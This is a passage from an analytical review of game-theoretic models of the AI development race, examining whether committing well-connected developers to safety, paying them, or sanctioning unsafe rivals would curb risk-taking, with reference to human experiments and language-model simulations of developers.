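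Developers now earn more by being safe, whatever their rival does. At a risk of 0.3, this is also best for the group. At 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 1.16 each and two safe ones only 1.01, so the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with risk-taking as the cooperative choice. When an unsafe developer is found out, its rival gets the whole market. A safe developer can gain this way but never gives its rival the same chance. Safety becomes best for the group once the risk exceeds 0.22.

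Cimpeanu and colleagues also give a formula for the risk above which safety has the individual advantage in a late race. At s = 1.5 it gives 0.64, but this holds only if nobody detects unsafe development. At a detection probability of 0.6, safety has the advantage at every level of risk.

Even at a risk of 0.1, developers can earn more on average when some of them are safe than when all are unsafe. A safe and an unsafe developer earn a combined 2.92, compared with 2.32 for two unsafe developers. When both are unsafe, both are found out in 36 per cent of rounds, and nobody serves the market in those rounds. In a well-mixed population, average income is highest, at 1.28, when about 40 per cent of developers are safe. Both studies compare only uniform populations, so their comparisons don't show this.

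### What the network changes by itself

Cimpeanu and colleagues first ran the race without committed developers, on a well-mixed population of 100, a lattice of 1,024 and scale-free networks of 1,000. Each developer started as safe or unsafe at random, raced against each of its neighbours and added up the payoffs. Developers then copied one another under the stochastic rule with K = 1. That value adds more noise than most of the cooperation studies used, but payoffs in the early race are so large that the strategy of the richer of two developers nearly always prevails.

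Placing developers on a lattice made almost no difference, whether they had four neighbours or eight. Along a straight border at a disaster risk of 0.5, a safe developer with three safe neighbours and one unsafe neighbour earns 3 × 51 + 1.8 = 154.8. The unsafe developer opposite, with one safe neighbour and three unsafe ones, earns 75.6 + 3 × 38.25 = 190.35, so unsafe development spreads. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators win at such a border because defectors earn nothing from one another, whereas unsafe developers still earn well from racing one another.

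Scale-free networks produced much more safety in the early dilemma zone, and clustering strengthened the effect. The gain was largest near the top of the zone, at risks of 0.65 and 0.78, where hubs became safe before the rest of the population. The gain was smaller at a risk of 0.5, and there was none at lower risks.

Hub incomes fit this pattern. Once its neighbours have copied it, a safe hub earns 51 per link. A safe hub with 50 links then earns as much as an unsafe hub with 56 links at a risk of 0.4, 67 links at 0.5 and 95 links at 0.65. The higher the risk, the larger the unsafe hubs that a safe one can convert. At a risk of 0.1, though, an unsafe hub needs only 37 links to match the safe one.

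In the late race, hubs tended to favour risk-taking. This helped developers when the disaster risk was low, but unsafe development also became more common at some risk levels where safety would have been better. This is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that scale-free networks reduce unsafe behaviour in both regimes. A more defensible claim is that hubs usually bring behaviour closer to what is best for the group, but can push risk-taking too far in the late race.

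Nearly all of this disappears when payoffs are normalised by degree, which removes the hubs' advantage as it did in the other games. At a disaster risk of 0.5, a safe hub with half its neighbours safe earns only 26.4 per link, so it copies an unsafe neighbour that earns 75.6 against rivals that are all safe. In the simulations, networks with normalised payoffs behaved much like lattices and well-mixed populations, with slight improvements in the early dilemma zone. In part of the late race, they produced more unsafe development where safety was preferable.

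For AI development, adding up payoffs means that a developer with 50 links competes in 50 separate races, each with its own prize of 10,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues justify this by noting that some companies compete in many markets and others in only a few. The assumption fits a single race for one decisive technology less well. When Han and colleagues put more than two teams into the same early race, the dilemma zone grew and the compliance zone disappeared, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. A committed safe hub in such a race would lose the prize to any unsafe rival, and its low income would give others little reason to copy it.

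### Committing the hubs, from the top down

Cimpeanu and colleagues then turned developers into committed agents, who always develop safely, starting with the most connected and continuing until they had converted the top 10 per cent. They sorted developers into three classes. The numbers below follow from the distribution of links, in which the largest hub in a network of 1,000 developers has about 77 links.

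| Class | Definition | Links | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree (hubs) | At least a third of the largest degree | 26 or more | about 9 |
| Medium degree | From the average degree up to that limit | 4 to 25 | about 290 |
| Low degree | Below the average degree | 2 or 3 | about 700 |

The top 10 per cent therefore consists of about nine hubs and 90 medium-degree developers, which together hold more than a third of all link ends.

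In each regime, the researchers tested one level of disaster risk at which the group does better if everyone is safe and one at which it does better if everyone is unsafe. For each network type, they averaged 25 runs on each of ten networks. The payoffs in the table are per rival and per round.

| Race | Disaster risk | Payoff if everyone is safe | Payoff if everyone is unsafe | Effect of committed safe hubs |
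|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 51 | 38.3 | Safety rises steeply with the first hubs, then levels off |
| Early | 0.1 | 51 | 68.9 | Unsafe development declines gradually |
| Late | 0.3 | 1.01 | 0.90 | One hub usually makes everyone safe |
| Late | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | One hub usually makes everyone safe |

### Early race: the first few hubs matter most

At a risk of 0.5, most of the gain came from making the hubs safe. The best-connected medium-degree developers added a smaller improvement, which soon levelled off. The effect was stronger on DMS networks than on BA networks. When the researchers made the same top 10 per cent of developers safe in reverse order, ending with the largest hub, there was no steep rise.

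Once its neighbours are unsafe, a committed developer with few links earns too little for them to copy it. The largest hub earns 3,927 a round if all 77 of its neighbours are safe, but only 139 if they are all unsafe. That is still more than the 114 earned by an unsafe neighbour whose only other link is to an unsafe rival, so the hub's least-connected neighbours can copy it and become safe again, which raises its income. A committed developer with 26 links earns only 47 when all its neighbours are unsafe, so none of them has a reason to copy it.

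At a risk of 0.1, where the developers do better if everyone is unsafe, committed hubs had less effect on safety. A committed hub can keep its own neighbours safe, but safety does not spread easily from hub to hub, because an unsafe hub earns as much as a safe one with only three quarters as many links. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as an advantage for an institution that does not know the disaster risk. It could commit a few hubs and gain much safety if the risk is moderate, while losing little innovation if it is low. The loss of innovation was larger on DMS networks, because hubs there moved other developers towards safety at both levels of risk, though more strongly at 0.5.

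### Late race: one hub decides for everyone

In the late race, committing only the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, to safety was enough to make everyone safe in most runs at both levels of risk. When the risk is 0.3, this is a success that takes very little intervention. When the risk is 0.1, it lowers the developers' average payoff by 13 per cent compared with universal risk-taking, and by 21 per cent compared with the best mix of safe and risky developers.

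One committed hub is so much more powerful in the late race because of the payoffs. If its neighbours switch to unsafe development, it ends up with a low payoff in the early race but a high one in the late race. In the late race, a committed hub with 77 links earns 77 if its neighbours are safe and 157 if they are unsafe. The second-largest hub, with about 54 links, earns at most 63 by being unsafe at a risk of 0.1. If the two are linked, the second-largest hub therefore copies the committed hub whenever it compares their payoffs, and its own neighbours then copy it.

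The rules of the simulation also help. Developers never switch strategies at random, so a population in which everyone is unsafe would stay that way, but one committed safe developer means there is always somebody safe to copy. Full safety is then the only state the population cannot leave, and every run would eventually reach it, wherever the committed developer sat in the network.

How long a population takes to become fully safe depends on how often developers copy a poorer neighbour. In a well-mixed early race at a risk of 0.5, an unsafe developer always earns at least 24.6 more than a safe one, so its chance of copying the safe one is at most about two in 100 billion. Committing 10 per cent of a well-mixed population to safety therefore had very little effect on the others. In the late race, the incomes of poorly connected developers often differ by only 1 or 2, which gives a 12 to 27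 per cent chance of copying the poorer one. The scale-free simulations ran for 10,000 generations, and the average developer had one chance to copy in each. That was long enough for the population to drift into full safety.

By the same reasoning, one hub committed to unsafe development would make universal risk-taking the only permanent state. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested committed unsafe developers only in well-mixed populations. The late result may therefore reflect the influence of a committed hub when payoffs are small, more than any advantage specific to safety.

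The researchers suggest that conditional strategies could prevent the loss of innovation. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In the well-mixed late race, such developers reduced the need to promote innovation, but the researchers did not add conditionally safe developers to the network model.

### Funding or speeding up the committed hubs

If a few committed hubs are not enough, an institution might make them more attractive to copy. In the study's supplement, the researchers tested this on DMS networks in the early race. They either added 200 to each committed developer's payoff, as if it developed at twice the normal speed while staying safe, or gave it 10 million so that others would always copy it. For comparison, all 1,000 developers together earn 204,000 a round if everyone is safe.

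Both methods improved safety only very slightly. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that targeting a very small, highly influential minority cannot entirely remove the tensions of the race.

Extra income for a safe hub adds little. A poorly connected developer might have two links, one to a committed safe hub and one to an unsafe hub. Both hubs earn far more than it does, so it copies whichever one it happens to compare itself with, and it is safe about half the time. Raising the safe hub's income from 4,000 to 10 million changes nothing, because the developer was already almost certain to copy that hub when comparing itself with it. As in the other games, extra income for a hub also has no effect on agents who have no link to it. Extra income helps mainly when the hub's neighbours have become unsafe and the hub can no longer earn enough to make them safe again.

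The supplement also reports that funding worked better when the disaster risk was low and speeding up worked better when it was high. The low-risk result makes sense, because unsafe hubs earn more at low risk and a bonus of 200 is too small to exceed their payoff. The high-risk result is harder to explain, because both methods only add to payoffs and the larger sum should work at least as well. The evidence consists of typical runs rather than averages over many, so the difference may be due to chance.

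It is also unclear how many developers received the money. The researchers describe them as a random 10 per cent of "high degree" individuals. If "high degree" means the hubs in the main experiment, about one developer in 1,000 was funded, and the test provides little evidence about funding all the hubs. If it means the most connected 10 per cent of the population, about 100 developers were committed and funded, and the small gain is much stronger evidence against the idea.

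According to the main text, enforcing safety for a select few can mitigate race tensions in nearly all cases, and can do so "without sacrificing innovation". The supplement contradicts the first claim for very small minorities in the early race. The late-race results contradict the second, because a single committed hub usually ended all risk-taking, including the kind that the researchers consider beneficial. The results support the narrower conclusion that, in an early race with a moderate disaster risk, committing the largest hubs to safety makes the rest of the network considerably safer, provided that payoffs add up over links and enough hubs are committed.

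### What commitment would cost, and whether it would last

The study counts committed developers but not the cost of committing them. In the early race at a risk of 0.5, a safe developer earns 24.6 less per round from each safe rival, and 36.45 less from each unsafe one, than it would by being unsafe. For the largest hub, the total loss is between 1,900 and 2,800 a round. The nine or so hubs together have about 440 link ends and would lose between 11,000 and 16,000 a round. The whole population gains 51,000 a round if it moves from fully unsafe to fully safe development, so compensating the hubs could be worthwhile, but only if most of the network follows them. Even after everyone else had become safe, the largest hub could still raise its income by almost half by becoming unsafe.

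An experiment with people suggests that this position is hard to hold. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a version of the race in pairs. Each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

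Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development than those who were ahead. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was not statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions. A committed safe developer with unsafe rivals is always falling behind.

The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Earlier race models, including the network study, often leave out reactions to an opponent's last move. These reactions could help committed hubs, because rivals might answer safety with safety instead of waiting until the hub became rich enough to copy. But a single unsafe rival could also set off a chain of unsafe choices among developers who are not committed.

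At s = 1.5, the model puts a disaster risk of 0.6 in the early dilemma zone and a risk of 0.9 in the compliance zone, so developers should behave very differently at the two risks. But Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often participants chose unsafe development. Their race was much shorter than the model's and had different payoffs, so the zone boundaries may not carry over exactly. An institution that wanted to use these boundaries to decide when hubs need to be committed to safety would still have to explain why participants did not react to the difference in risk.

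## Would payments to leading developers do the same?

Payments to leading developers probably would not do the same by themselves. Cimpeanu and colleagues assumed that their best-connected developers would be safe and counted no cost for making them so. An institution that cannot dictate how a company works has to make safety worth choosing. In the race game this takes a large payment, which influences other developers only if they copy rich rivals, as the network model assumes. An experiment found little sign that people do this.

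### How large would the payment have to be?

A developer that weighs up its options needs at least as much as it gives up by being safe. At a disaster risk of 0.5, that is 24.6 a round for each safe rival (75.6 minus 51) and 36.45 for each unsafe one. The same payoffs give the amounts at other risks:

| Disaster risk | Payment per round, safe rival | Payment per round, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
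| 0.4 | 39.7 | 44.1 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 36.5 |
| 0.65 | 1.9 | 25.0 |
| 0.8 | none | 13.5 |

A fixed payment can waste a lot of money. At a risk of 0.65, the largest hub, with 77 links, needs a payment of about 1,920 a round while all its rivals are unsafe, but only about 150 once they are all safe. To save the difference, the institution has to monitor the hub's rivals as well as the hub.

In one test, Cimpeanu and colleagues gave committed developers a bonus of 200 a round, which would not have been enough to make a hub choose safety. At a risk of 0.5, the bonus offsets the loss from acting safely against eight safe rivals or five unsafe ones, and a hub has at least 26 rivals.

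Much of the payment against a safe rival exists only because the model compares income per round, which rewards finishing sooner. Income per race gives a different picture at a risk of 0.5:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 5,100 | 120 |
| **Unsafe** | 5,040 | 2,550 |

A developer now earns slightly more by being safe than unsafe if its rival is safe, so it needs compensation only if its rival is unsafe. An institution could promise to pay each developer a little over 2,430 if it is safe and its rival is not. If both developers believed the promise, both would be safe and the institution would pay nothing.

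Agents in the network simulations don't calculate what they could gain by cutting corners. If everyone around the largest hub is safe, the hub has no unsafe neighbour to copy, so it stays safe without payment. A company in that position would see the potential gain and would want about 1,900 a round to stay safe.

### Slowing unsafe rivals or speeding up safe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards and sanctions in the early race. The incentives come from other developers and change a developer's speed instead of adding money. A developer might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed one up by sharing knowledge or staff. The population is 100 well-mixed developers, so none is more influential than the others.

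A punisher is always safe, and after a rival's unsafe move it reduces the rival's speed at some cost to its own. Suppose both lose the same amount x, which is less than the unsafe speed s. The race then lasts r rounds, and imitation favours punishers over unsafe developers if

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}\qquad\text{with}\qquad r=\frac{W-x}{s-x}$$

With s = 1.5 and W = 100, this gives:

| Speed lost by each side | Rounds until the race ends | Punishers have the advantage if the disaster risk is above |
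|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 or more | never ends | 0.33 |

In the last row, punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, although punishing slows them as much as it slows their unsafe rival. The rival stays half a step faster, so punishers never win the prize this way. They delay the prize until it is worth little per round, so the result depends on the same assumption about time as the payment does.

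Unsafe development keeps coming back. When every developer is safe, those who never punish others earn as much as those who do, and can spread by chance. Unsafe developers then outcompete them, punishers outcompete the unsafe developers, and the cycle repeats.

A rewarder is also always safe, and it speeds up a partner that has just made a safe move. If the reward adds s_β to the partner's speed and costs the rewarder s_α, imitation favours rewarders over unsafe developers if

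$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}$$

The reward therefore helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the rewarder. To work throughout the dilemma zone, the gain must exceed the loss by two steps a round, which is twice a safe developer's normal speed. Rewarders stay rare because other safe developers accept rewards without giving any, but rewarders can still displace unsafe developers and make room for safe ones. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, unless rewards greatly slowed the rewarder and greatly sped up the recipient.

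Punishment can also promote more safety than is best for developers as a group. If a punisher gives up 0.1 of its speed to cut a rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, it moves at 0.9 and wins the prize. Punishers therefore spread even at a disaster risk of 0.1, where developers as a group earn more if everyone is unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and did not find it with rewards. They recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high. This recommendation counts only the developers' own income, so large losses to outsiders would weaken the case against sanctions.

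These rewards go to safe developers racing other safe developers, so they don't help a safe developer beat an unsafe one. An outside institution could instead raise the safe developer's speed in that race, and an increase of slightly more than 0.5 would be enough for it to win. This resembles paying only cooperators with a defecting neighbor. Cimpeanu and colleagues' test of faster hubs was different because it raised the hubs' income without taking the prize away from their unsafe rivals.

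### Incentives that need little or no budget

Payments are only one way to change developers' incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists public praise and criticism, legal penalties, and larger market shares for responsible developers. It adds that developers could agree in advance to share the gains from winning.

In the race game, such an agreement could make safety the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose two developers will split the prize equally whoever wins, and the disaster risk is 0.5. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns about 38 a round and a safe one earns 51. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer earns 38 and a safe one earns at least 39, even if a disaster wipes out the prize half of the time. Safety is the better choice throughout the dilemma zone, and the institution pays nothing, but it must make sure that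 the winner hands over 5,000, half the prize.

Customers can also provide the incentive. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users decide whether to adopt AI products, and some pay for news coverage that identifies unsafe developers correctly with probability q. Among these readers, safety pays for a developer if

$$(2q-1)\,b_c>c_c$$

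where b_c is what the developer earns from each user and c_c is the cost of safety. Coverage sometimes led to safe products and widespread adoption, but not when it was too unreliable, or when news or safety cost too much. Success also undermines the incentive. Once every product is safe, users who adopt without checking do better than readers, so fewer people pay for the scrutiny that keeps developers safe. Both populations in the model are well mixed, so it does not show whether scrutiny of leading developers would be enough.

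### Do people copy successful rivals?

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their race experiment, of whom 340 completed it. Each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and the winner received a prize of 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. At these three risk levels, participants chose unsafe development 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time.

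The lack of a difference between the two higher risks makes it harder to calculate the right payment. For a winner who is always unsafe, raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the expected prize from 40 units to 10. If participants did not react to that drop, a payment or fine of about 30 units might not change their behaviour much either. The researchers had predicted in advance that the higher risk would make people act more safely, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction.

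Participants followed their rival's last move whether or not the rival was winning. They could see the rival's earnings and progress, so they could have copied rivals who were doing well. In that case, a rival's unsafe move should have had more influence when the rival was ahead, but the estimates lean slightly the other way and are not statistically significant.

This doesn't show whether developers copy success, since each participant ran only one race against one rival. In the network model, developers look at how others have done and change their approach for the next race. If participants had copied winners, they would mostly have copied unsafe behaviour, because winners chose it 16 percentage points more often than losers.

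Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an imitation model to the results. The best fit had very weak imitation (β = 0.01, compared with 1 in the network study). At that strength, a player copies someone who earned 50 units more with a probability of only 0.62. Hubs could still be influential, because a hub that earns 2,000 units more than a small neighbour is almost certain to be copied even at this value. Whether developers respond to income at all therefore matters more than how strongly they respond.

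A hub's influence would spread much less far if developers responded to their rivals' last moves than if they copied successful rivals. Given the experiment's odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9, developers who choose unsafe development 60 per cent of the time after a rival's unsafe move would choose it about 45 per cent of the time after a safe one. A hub paid to be safe in every round would then reduce unsafe choices among its direct rivals by about 15 percentage points. Those rivals would reduce unsafe choices among their other rivals by only about 2 points, and the effect one step further out would be a fraction of a point. This estimate is generous because it treats a statistical association as cause and effect.

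### Can language models stand in for developers?

Simulated players would be a cheap way to test payments before trying them on companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race against copies of themselves. They compared 420 sequences of the models' choices with 340 from the human experiment over the first five rounds. The table gives the results for people and four of the models. The last column shows the best predictor of the next unsafe choice and its share of the total predictive weight.

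| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind (44%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 54 per cent of the time, almost as often as people did, but no single factor explained its choices well. A model can therefore match the human average and still respond differently to an incentive.

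The models may also work out the incentives incorrectly. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules of the game correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An institution that used such simulations to set a payment could be measuring the effect of its own wording.

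### A handful of developers instead of a thousand

Cimpeanu and colleagues write that they cannot be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like. They justify giving developers unequal numbers of links by citing research on collaboration between firms and co-authorship among scientists, neither of which shows who races against whom. In their generated networks of 1,000 developers, the hubs are powerful because they are linked to so many small developers.

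If the leading developers are a handful of companies that all compete with one another, none of them is a hub. Getting a few of them to commit to safety then gives the rest no reason to follow, as in the well-mixed early race.

The payments also grow if all the developers compete for one prize instead of racing in pairs. Suppose the others are safe and the market income is small enough to ignore. A safe developer then gets an equal share of a prize worth 100 a round, while a single unsafe developer takes the whole prize sooner, which is worth 75 a round after allowing for the risk of disaster. The institution has to pay every developer the difference:

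| Developers in the race | Payment to each per round | Total per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 42 | 125 |
| 5 | 55 | 275 |
| 10 | 65 | 650 |

With three or more developers, the payments exceed the value of the prize. Leaving one developer out to save money does not work, because that developer can win the race by being unsafe. An agreement to share the prize equally avoids this problem. With five developers, an unsafe one would get 15 a round and a safe one 20, and a safe developer gets more than an unsafe one for any number of developers.

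It is unclear whether having more rivals makes real decision-makers less safe. Pham and colleagues ran small trials with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed, so the trials do not isolate the effect of adding rivals.

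Leading developers could still influence companies outside their own race. In the network model, companies copy the same companies they compete with, but a small company might adopt a leader's safety practices without competing for the same prize. The leader's example would then matter even if safety did not earn the leader more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments* models incentives without a network, while the network study includes hubs committed to safety but does not estimate what it would cost to secure that commitment. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list as an open question which interventions could steer developers, users and regulators towards safe AI.
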